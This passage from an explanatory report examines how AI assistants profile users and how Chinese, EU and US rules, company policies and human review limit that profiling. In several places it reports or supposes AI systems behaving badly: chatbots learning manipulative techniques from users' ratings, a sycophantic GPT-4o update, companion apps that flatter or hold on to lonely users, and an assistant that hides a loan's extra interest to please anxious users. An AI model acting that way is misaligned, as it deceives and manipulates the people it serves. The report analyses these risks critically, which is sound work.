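| Each two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time |
| A user who is a minor | Switch to a mode for minors and offer a way to complain |

The December 2025 draft went further and would have made providers assess users' emotional states and levels of dependence, according to The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction*. The final text has no such general duty, and most of the duties in the table begin once the provider has found a problem. But a provider that never looked for problems would not comply, because providers must also identify safety risks promptly and be able to warn about over-dependence, and official safety assessments examine how well they recognise extreme situations. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, summed up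 the measures as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress, which fairly describes what providers will have to do.

Detecting dependence would face the same base-rate problem as detecting crises. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as for crises. A false positive would do less harm here, because the only required response is a reminder.

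The measures also forbid some conduct outright. Providers may not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. They may not make replacing human contact or creating dependence a goal of the service, or offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. When a user asks to leave, the service has to stop, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This would rule out a companion app that answers a goodbye with "Leaving already?", and it protects lonely users without requiring the provider to identify them.

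Without legal grounds or the user's consent, a provider also may not pass conversations to third parties or train models on the sensitive personal information in them. Providers must let users copy and delete their chat history. Fines are modest, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone is harmed, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

The duty to phone somebody is the riskiest part. Requiring clear signs should reduce false alarms but lead to more missed crises. Even a correct alert could go to the wrong person, since a suicidal teenager's guardian may be the cause of the trouble, and the text makes no exception for that. It also doesn't define an extreme mood swing or specify how long a provider may keep a record of one.

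In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) also ask for more precision. They criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and they propose adding mental state as a factor. A 30-year-old with severe depression may well need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old. But to apply that rule, a provider would have to classify its users by mental state, which would require more emotional profiling.

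### When a protective profile gets a second use

A company can also use a profile built to protect people for other purposes. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's age estimate as a necessary step towards giving adults access to previously restricted content. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" with erotic chat. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan. In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the mode indefinitely, but said it was still coming.

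The second use can make an error more harmful. In the example with a million accounts, the system misses 8,000 minors. At present those teenagers get the ordinary adult ChatGPT, but with an adult mode they might also get erotic chats. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable for the first use and far too high for the second.

OpenAI has set tighter limits on its safety summaries, which it introduced in May 2026. A separate model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT can take them into account in a later conversation. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. In its internal tests across several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.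 They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, so they were mostly but not always accurate.

The company has also said it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber security. That might be sensible, but a user who had accepted a note about their distress would have reason to object if the same system began recording their questions about viruses. The summaries already describe both people who may need help and people who may be dangerous, and a reader could confuse the two.

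A summary might also affect answers that have nothing to do with safety. To check this, OpenAI compared everyday responses with and without summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference for either. Preferences are a weak test, though, as the similar ratings in the stock-picking experiment showed. A paired-profile test would be better. OpenAI could attach a summary about self-harm to the loan question and see whether the recommendation changes.

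Records can also leave the organisation that made them. According to Scientific American, US border officials in 2018 turned away several Canadians who had survived suicide attempts, because of information in a police database. A chatbot company's records of suicidal users could be shared in the same way. The Petrie-Flom Center article recommended that laws ban companies from sharing predictions of suicide risk, or allow it only for research and a few similar purposes. It cited as its reason for caution a US Supreme Court decision against a Vermont law that had restricted the sale of pharmacy records to some buyers while allowing other uses. Under the European rule of purpose limitation, data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

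### What a rule has to specify

A written policy can prevent much of this if it names the trigger, the effect, how long the effect lasts, and how the user can appeal. The existing rules are uneven on these points:

| Rule | Trigger | Effect | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's age prediction | The system estimates that the user is under 18, or is unsure | ChatGPT for Teens | Until the estimate changes or the user proves their age | Selfie or ID |
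| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | More cautious responses | "A limited time" | None described |
| SB 243 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | No stored profile needed | None specified |
| China's crisis duty | Clear signs of danger or major loss | Intervention and a call to a contact | Not specified | General complaints procedure |

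The best triggers need little inference. China's two-hour reminder needs only a clock, and SB 243 starts from what the user has said. When a rule depends on an estimate, it should state the score at which it applies. Otherwise a company can change who is affected without changing the policy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company was adjusting such thresholds because its classifiers had underestimated how serious some content was. That was a good reason, but each adjustment also changes the number of false alarms, and the public can't see by how much.

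Policy writers should specify both what a profile changes in a response and what stays the same. A tester can check "Add the number of a crisis line and answer the rest of the question as usual", whereas "Respond with extra care" could cover almost anything, including a vaguer answer about a loan. Stronger effects need better evidence. If a flag would lead to a phone call, a person should review it first, which requires staff.

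Expiry dates for flags matter because false alarms add up. If each week a detector wrongly flagged 1% of users who were never in crisis, and the errors were independent from week to week, about 41% of those users would have at least one flag after a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice the share would be lower, because the same people, such as a novelist writing about a suicide, would trigger the detector repeatedly. But the share would still grow over time if the system never deleted its flags.

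An appeal should not delay help in an emergency. If a profile notes that a user may be suicidal, a chatbot can give the hotline number at once and let the user remove the note later. To remove it, the user has to know that it exists. Telling somebody "we have recorded that you may be suicidal" could be upsetting, so the wording needs care.

A policy should not require a system to change a loan comparison because a profile describes the user as "anxious about money, easily reassured". That entry is a guess about the user's character, and nobody has identified a harm that acting on it would prevent. A rule based on what the user wrote would be easier to justify: "If the user has mentioned a missed payment in the past 90 days and asks about a loan, state the total interest and offer details of free debt advice, unless the user has said that the problem is solved." Someone to whom the system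 applied this rule by mistake would only have to read two extra sentences.

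## Which uses of profiles are prohibited, and which are not?

A written rule can also forbid a profile from having a particular effect. The European Union has detailed rules of this kind in its AI Act, the GDPR and its law on online platforms. They ban certain purposes, methods and kinds of data rather than personalisation in general, so two assistants could recommend the same loan to the same person and only one of them break the law.

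### Manipulation and vulnerability

Article 5 of the AI Act bans several uses of AI. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on harmful manipulation applies only when four conditions all hold. Somebody must supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

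The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. One of their examples is a system that uses personal data to write messages for an individual that are so persuasive they cause significant harm.

Manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques because its training rewarded them, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. But it makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A company whose chatbot had learned to flatter lonely people would probably argue that this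 was incidental, and it's unclear whether a court would agree.

Authorities normally ask whether a technique would impair the judgement of an average person in the targeted group. For highly personalised manipulation, the Commission says they may consider the effect on the individual instead. This matters because a comforting phrase that works on somebody labelled "easily reassured" might have no effect on most people.

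Persuasion remains lawful. In the Commission's view, a system that bases recommendations on users' preferences is persuading them if it works openly and gives them control. It considers a system manipulative if it secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Openness helps a company's case but isn't enough, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

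The harm condition keeps many uses outside the prohibition. The Commission would allow a companion app to use a human-like manner to keep people engaged, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. It would even allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban still requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. Being over-indebted or temporarily unemployed can count as a specific economic situation. The Commission's example is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in serious financial trouble.

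Loneliness doesn't count as a protected vulnerability, because anybody can be lonely. A companion app that exploited the profile entry "lonely since the divorce" could therefore violate only the general ban on manipulation, and that violation is harder to prove.

*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, written while the Act was still a proposal, argued that the definition of vulnerability should include any psychological difference between people that a system measures and exploits. It also argued that the Act should recognise harm to people's time and autonomy. Legislators extended the ban beyond subliminal techniques, as the paper had recommended, but kept the short list of vulnerabilities. The wider definition would cover a label such as "easily reassured". It would also raise doubts about a tutor that explains things more slowly to an anxious pupil, because a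 court would have to decide in each case whether the system was exploiting the difference or accommodating it.

The same piece proposed that companies get informed consent before running experiments that materially alter people's behaviour. The aim is reasonable, but a strict consent requirement would make it harder to randomly switch profiles on and off for real users, which is one of the better ways to test whether a profile influences them.

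### Labels that follow people elsewhere

The AI Act also bans some social scoring, and the ban could apply to labels from an assistant's memory. The Commission counts a label as a score if it comes from evaluating someone over a period, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics a system has inferred. Such a score becomes illegal if it leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated social context, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

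Suppose an assistant's developer sold the label "anxious about money" to a letting agency, whose software then rejected the user as a tenant. The label came from remarks the user made while asking for advice about a missed payment, a different context from a tenancy application, and the rejection is clearly unfavourable treatment. This would at least come close to the banned practice and might fall within it.

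A credit score calculated from relevant financial data to decide on a loan is much easier to defend. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a German credit-scoring company was carrying out profiling under the GDPR, and the Commission notes that such scoring could break the AI Act if it met the other conditions.

### Why typed text escapes the emotion ban

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators were mainly concerned that the science behind these systems is weak and that employees and students are in a poor position to refuse them.

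The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or a person's voice. The article that contains the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it with the same restriction. According to its guidelines, a system that infers emotions from the content of a text is outside the ban, whereas one that infers them from the way somebody types is inside it:

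| What an employer's system uses to infer emotions | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| The words in an employee's messages | No |
| The rhythm of an employee's typing | Yes |
| The tone of an employee's voice | Yes |
| The tone of a customer's voice | No, but the system counts as high-risk |

Most of the emotional profiling that chatbots do is therefore not emotion recognition under the Act. If an employee typed "I can't face another week of this" into the company's assistant, the employer could use software to label them as close to burnout without breaking this ban. Detecting burnout from the employee's voice would be illegal, and the Commission says the medical exception would not cover it.

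The distinction is hard to justify by the reasons for the ban, since an employee is no freer to refuse when the inference is drawn from text, and the inference may be no more reliable. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, by the American privacy group EPIC, lists text among the inputs to emotion recognition, alongside faces, voices and heart rates. But a ban that included text would be difficult to apply, because any capable language model can infer a mood from a message, and an assistant that suggests a less angry version of an email has to do so. A narrower rule could prohibit employers from storing such inferences or using them to assess staff.

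The ban's boundaries are uncertain even for biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Commission doesn't distinguish moods from emotions. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a system that can infer emotions but has another main purpose, such as transcribing meetings.

Text not covered by this ban can still fall under data-protection law. In 2022 the Hungarian data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings, and ordered the bank to stop. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the authority did not explicitly classify the recordings as biometric data. A regulator could therefore apply much of the same reasoning to typed messages.

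### What companies have to disclose, and when

Emotion recognition from biometric data counts as high-risk when the Act doesn't ban it. High-risk systems have to meet further requirements, but an agreement in May 2026 postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July, and that the deadline is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as machinery.

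The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide them into four:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.
- Organisations must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.
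- Organisations must label deepfakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

None of these duties requires a company to tell users that a profile has changed an answer. A chatbot can display a clear notice that it is an AI system and still drop the more expensive hotels from a list because of a remark the user made last year. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the duty to identify an AI system doesn't cover advertising software that uses data about someone, such as the last website they visited, without exchanging information with them.

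### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR covers part of this gap because it applies to personal data whatever technique a company uses. To build a user profile, a company needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't outweigh. It also has to tell users what it uses their data for.

Purpose limitation restricts the use of data for new purposes. A company that wants to do this without consent generally has to consider how closely the purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. A user who mentions a monthly budget while asking about loans would expect the assistant to remember it the next time they ask about loans, but not necessarily expect the company to use it to choose which lender's advertisement to show them.

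This rule depends on how a company describes its original purpose. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific and explicit, but privacy policies often contain phrases such as "to personalise your experience". If regulators accept a phrase like that, almost any use of memory is compatible with it.

A company may process special-category data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The restriction also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a case about Meta the following year, the court added that the restriction applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a company's guess about a user's health isn't exempt just because it might be wrong.

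The label "anxious about money" is a borderline case of health data. Worrying about an overdraft isn't an illness, so a regulator might treat the label as ordinary personal data. "Shows signs of an anxiety disorder" would almost certainly be health data, although a model could infer either label from the same messages.

Users can ask for a copy of their personal data, including what a company has inferred about them. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right to obtain their ChatGPT memories. The right is less useful when the profile is a string of numbers. Somebody who learned that their weight on the third function of a reward model was 0.8 would still not know what the system had inferred about them.

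Users can also object to profiling that a company bases on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the company must always stop. Users who consented to profiling can instead withdraw their consent. The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. But users can only object to a profile if they know or suspect it exists, and they are less likely to do so when personalisation is hidden.

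### Advertising and recommendations

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans two kinds of profile-based advertising on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms may not target advertisements through profiling that uses special-category data, and they may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors.

Recommendations are less restricted. Platforms must explain the main factors that determine what they recommend, and the largest platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. The DSA also prohibits platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users.

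These rules probably don't apply to most chatbot conversations. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. It is less clear whether the rules apply to a chatbot inside a search engine or social network, which has its own duties under the DSA. The European Commission gives chatbots as an example of how the AI Act's bans can apply to companies that the DSA does not cover.

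As a result, the same advertisement can fall under different laws. If a video platform inferred that someone was depressed and used this to target them with an advertisement for supplements, it would break the DSA. If the advertisement appeared beside a private chatbot conversation, a regulator would probably have to rely on the GDPR, or on the AI Act if the harm was serious enough.

Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation on political advertising has barred advertisers from using special-category data to profile people for online political advertisements. They may use other personal data only if they collected it from the person and have that person's explicit consent. The regulation covers only advertisements, so it would not apply to the differences that Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found in ChatGPT's ordinary answers when it had information about a user's political opinions.

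Some US states have banned particular uses. Utah's H.B. 452 (2025) covers chatbots that offer something like conversations with a therapist. A supplier may not use what a user types to decide whether to show them an advertisement, what to advertise, or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. Unlike the AI Act's manipulation ban, this rule requires proof only that the supplier used the messages to select or tailor the advertisement, not that the advertisement distorted anyone's decision or caused significant harm. But the law might not protect a user who confides in a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

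Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state. Unlike the EU's emotion ban, its wording isn't limited to biometric data, so it should also cover typed messages.

### What companies forbid themselves

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, covers manipulation more broadly than the AI Act does. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. The promise is not limited to cases of significant harm, but it is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

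The *Model Spec* also ranks its instructions by authority. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which the model may set aside without being explicitly asked, for example because of the user's history. Personalisation may not override anything above that level. A profile could lead ChatGPT to swear more with a user who likes swearing, but not to give instructions for building a weapon. How much this protects a borrower depends on whether the relevant rule, such as one against leaving out important facts, ranks above a guideline.

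OpenAI also commits to being open when it adapts its models' behaviour significantly, such as through system messages or because of local laws. This commitment would cover a new rule for a whole country more clearly than a memory entry that changes one person's hotel list. The ranking of instructions also applies to the models that other developers build on, but the limit on personalisation and the commitment to openness cover only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, other developers to follow these two principles. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

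Google and Anthropic have published narrower limits on memory. When Google introduced deeper personalisation in Gemini in January 2026, it said the assistant would aim not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but would discuss them if the user asked. In 2025, Anthropic said Claude's memory focused mainly on people's work, and it let users hold conversations that were kept out of memory. OpenAI's similar attempt to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details showed that a model can misjudge what is sensitive or related to work.

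The companies differ more on advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose the content and advertisements people see on its other services, although not at first in the EU or the UK. It said it would exclude sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics from advertising. The list didn't include money worries, so someone who asked about an overdraft fee might later see an advertisement for a loan.

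In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It said these would relate to the conversation but not influence the answers, that users could turn off personalised advertising, and that no advertisements would appear near subjects such as health or politics. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no advertising. These policies may have changed since.

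Keeping advertisers out of an assistant's answers removes one motive for manipulating users. But even without advertisers, a profile can lead an assistant to recommend higher prices, as in Priyanshu and colleagues' flight experiments.

### Would a total ban be better?

A ban on all personalisation would be easier to enforce than most of these rules. If no profile may affect an answer, any difference beyond chance in a paired-profile test would show a breach. Nobody would have to decide whether a technique was manipulative, whether the user was vulnerable, or how much harm is significant. A ban would also give companies less reason to collect intimate details, so they would have less to leak or reuse.

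Milder measures can also fail unnoticed. Telling a model to check whether it needs the profile can remove its remarks about the user but leave most of the narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured. A regulator who read only the answers might then conclude that the problem had been solved.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes further dangers that go beyond a single answer. A system that makes assumptions from someone's location or demographic group puts them in a category they never agreed to. If many people's assistants reinforce their existing opinions, society could become more divided. The paper classifies possible effects but doesn't estimate how likely or severe they are.

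However, a total ban on profiles would also remove their benefits. An assistant could not remember that a user has a peanut allergy or needs explanations in plain language. Users could repeat such things in every conversation, but this would be hardest on those whom the standard version suits least. Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that the effort of customising a system may fall most heavily on minorities.

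An assistant that nobody can personalise isn't neutral either, because it gives every user the developers' assumptions. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers have typically shaped models with feedback from fewer than 100 people, under guidelines from a small number of researchers. They cite WebGPT, which prioritised Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

The scope of the ban is also hard to define. Suppose a user keeps a note that reads "vegetarian, can't pay more than £200 a month" and pastes it into every new chat. The assistant would presumably be allowed to read it, since it is part of the prompt. If the user installs an app that pastes the note automatically, the result is much the same as memory. Even without a note, a model can infer things about people from the way they write.

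Finally, a ban on profiles would leave most of a chatbot's influence intact. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness on political issues, and chatbots also flatter people they have no information about. Inferred emotional labels could have larger effects over months or years, which researchers have hardly studied. That possibility is a reason to restrict those labels, but not to stop an assistant from remembering a user's allergy.

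### Bounded personalisation

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits. The law forbids personalising a model to produce things like child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might allow a model with far-left or far-right views and another only centrist ones. Users can then personalise whatever the law and the company allow, such as the style and reading level of answers.

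This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but Kirk and colleagues designed it mainly for harmful content. An assistant could recommend the five-year loan for a good reason or a bad one, and a limit on content would allow both because the recommendation itself is acceptable. Under their proposal, users could also control memory settings freely because these settings pose little risk to others. But a label such as "easily reassured" poses a risk to the user, who may not know that it exists.

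The three levels could work for such labels if they also limited what data companies may use in profiles and for what purposes. The law could prohibit companies from using inferred emotions to sell things, as Utah's does for advertising in therapy chatbots. Within the law, companies could publish which kinds of inference they store, and users could decide which of these may affect their answers. Users would lose very little from a ban on using their inferred emotions to sell things, but they would get worse advice if systems were not allowed to remember what they had said about their budget.

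Kirk and colleagues also distinguish between explicit and implicit personalisation. Users state preferences consciously, but a system can infer a preference without the user thinking about it. That supports stricter limits on inferences than on statements. Giving people what they asked for can also do harm, however. Kirk and colleagues warn that a system that relies on users' ratings may reinforce their biases more.

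### The two loans under European law

The loans in the running example are in pounds, and the AI Act would not normally protect a borrower in Britain. Suppose instead that the user lives in Dublin and the same figures are in euros. Whether a use of the profile is lawful would then depend mainly on why the assistant used it and what it left out:

| What the assistant does | Likely position in the EU |
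|---|---|
| Recommends the five-year loan because the user said they can't pay more than €200 a month | Lawful |
| Uses gentler wording because of the label "anxious about money", but gives all the figures | Lawful if the company has a legal basis for the label and has been open about profiling |
| Leaves out the extra interest because of the label, with nothing to gain from it | Probably outside the AI Act's bans, but open to challenge under the GDPR's fairness rule |
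| Secretly recommends the costlier loan to anxious users because the lender pays for this | Probably illegal under consumer law, and under the AI Act if the harm is significant |
| Steers an over-indebted user towards a loan they can't repay | Probably banned as exploiting their economic situation |
| States the total interest because the user mentioned a missed payment | Lawful |

The last use resembles one that the European Commission explicitly allows. Banks may take a client's age or economic situation into account to protect and support vulnerable people, provided they comply with other laws on lending, data and discrimination.

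The harm condition could decide whether the secret recommendation is prohibited. The five-year loan costs about €610 more in interest, or roughly €10 a month. Suppose 100,000 users have the label, and it makes the assistant recommend the costlier loan to an additional 12% of them. If all 12,000 follow the advice, they pay about €7.3 million more in total. The European Commission considers how many people a practice affects, but it says the harm must be significant for each individual. A court might well decide that €10 a month is not significant.

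European consumer law has no such threshold. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, it is enough that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a different decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorted way. The directive covers the promotion and sale of products, so a lender's own chatbot would clearly have to comply. An independent assistant with no stake in the sale might not have to, because its developer could argue that the assistant was only giving information.

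In the remaining case, the assistant omits the extra interest only because it has learned that anxious users like short, comforting answers. No advertiser has paid for this, the user's loss is modest, and the label "anxious" may not count as health data. The user can demand a copy of the label and object to it, but the copy would not show whether the label had affected the recommendation. The developer could find out with a paired-profile test, but none of these laws expressly requires one.

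## What can human review do, and how would a complete set of limits work?

Human review means a check by a person with the authority to block or reverse a profile entry or its effect. The reviewer could be an employee, an official or the user. For example, an employee who compared the loan answer with the chats behind it might notice that the extra interest was missing. The timing of a review largely determines what the reviewer can catch.

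### Four points at which a person can step in

Human review can begin before the system stores an inference. The messages are still available then, so a reviewer can see that three late-night chats and a polite "thanks" are thin evidence for the label "easily reassured". But an employee couldn't tell whether the label was true of someone they had never met, and there would be far too many entries to check. The 80 people who donated their ChatGPT data to Dash and colleagues had about 26 memory entries each on average. For a million such users, checking every entry for 30 seconds would take employees about 213,000 hours. Users are therefore the only realistic reviewers of most entries, and they usually know best whether an entry is true.

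A person can also check a profile just before it affects somebody. This suits rare and serious actions, such as phoning an emergency contact, because the reviewer knows what harm a mistake would do. It can't work for ordinary answers, which users expect within seconds. It also doesn't help people the system has overlooked, because the reviewer sees only flagged accounts.

Reviewing a rule or a model before release covers millions of answers at once. It can reveal tendencies that no single conversation shows, such as recommending the costlier loan to 31% of users with one label and 19% of users with another. But reviewers can judge only what the tests cover, and their review helps only if the company acts on it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

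A complaint gives the reviewer a real case and the user's side of it. One complaint can lead to a correction for everybody with the same problem. However, complaints don't reveal hidden personalisation or mistakes that suit the user.

### When the law requires a human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a refusal of credit. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or because the person has explicitly consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

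A token human check is not enough to avoid these rules. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data-protection authority, explains that a decision is "solely" automated when no human meaningfully intervenes. A decision would still be solely automated if an employee approved every recommendation without reading it. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, also lists as a myth the idea that human supervision stops a decision from being automated.

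An ordinary chatbot reply rarely triggers Article 22. An assistant that compares two loans gives information, and the user decides what to do with it. But the European regulators' 2017 guidelines on profiling suggest that even advertising could have a significant effect if a company repeatedly showed high-interest loans to somebody with money problems. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score. By the same reasoning, an assistant's label "anxious about money" might count as a decision if a bank relied on it in the same way.

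The AI Act's human-oversight duty applies to high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness but not normally a general assistant that explains loans. Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, and override its output. It doesn't guarantee that a person will review any particular borrower's case.

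Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws include too little about the quality of human oversight. In a more practical checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks organisations to document their oversight, train the people who do it, and make it stricter where the risk is higher. Under this approach, an alert to a teenager's parents would need a formal review, while a recipe suggestion would need hardly any.

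### How well do people correct a computer?

Human review is worth little if the reviewer agrees with whatever the computer suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount the evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong:

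| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictional, and real products may make fewer mistakes or different ones, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

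Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to checking profile entries. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports and a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, then asked whether the figure was right. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

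The label "easily reassured" would probably be as hard to catch as the last kind of error. The user wrote "thanks, I feel better", so a reviewer who compares the label with the chat will find words that seem to support it. To reject the label, the reviewer has to ask whether those words justify a claim about the user's character.

In the same experiment, participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures than those who didn't. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer figures that were right. But a company that wants reviewers to remove doubtful labels should probably not make them write a replacement each time. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. People with a less favourable view of AI did better, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

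Lending has the same problem. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one. Fixing the system helped more in this case than having a person check it. According to the European Commission's summary of the study, decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected them.

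Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

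*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own jobs. The Pakistani trial suggests that experts can still show the bias on such tasks, though it used written cases rather than patients.

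Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to automation bias than comparable members of the public when an algorithm helped them identify military targets. Military education may have helped, but the researchers could not assign it at random, so other differences between the groups might explain the result.

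People can also reject a computer's output when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Employees who review crisis flags could similarly dismiss a correct flag after repeated false alarms.

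Giving reviewers information about an AI's reliability can help them judge its output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half also saw the model's usual accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A company could similarly warn reviewers when other models rate a label as poorly supported by the messages, although those models might make the same mistake as the first.

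*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases that are known to be wrong and, when the company measures how many cases they get through, making sure that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers. Without that protection, a reviewer with a daily target has a good reason to accept a plausible label.

### People who read flagged chats

OpenAI has used human reviewers for some of its most serious alerts since September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), if the system detects signs that a teenager with a linked parent account may be thinking about self-harm, "a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation". If the reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out.

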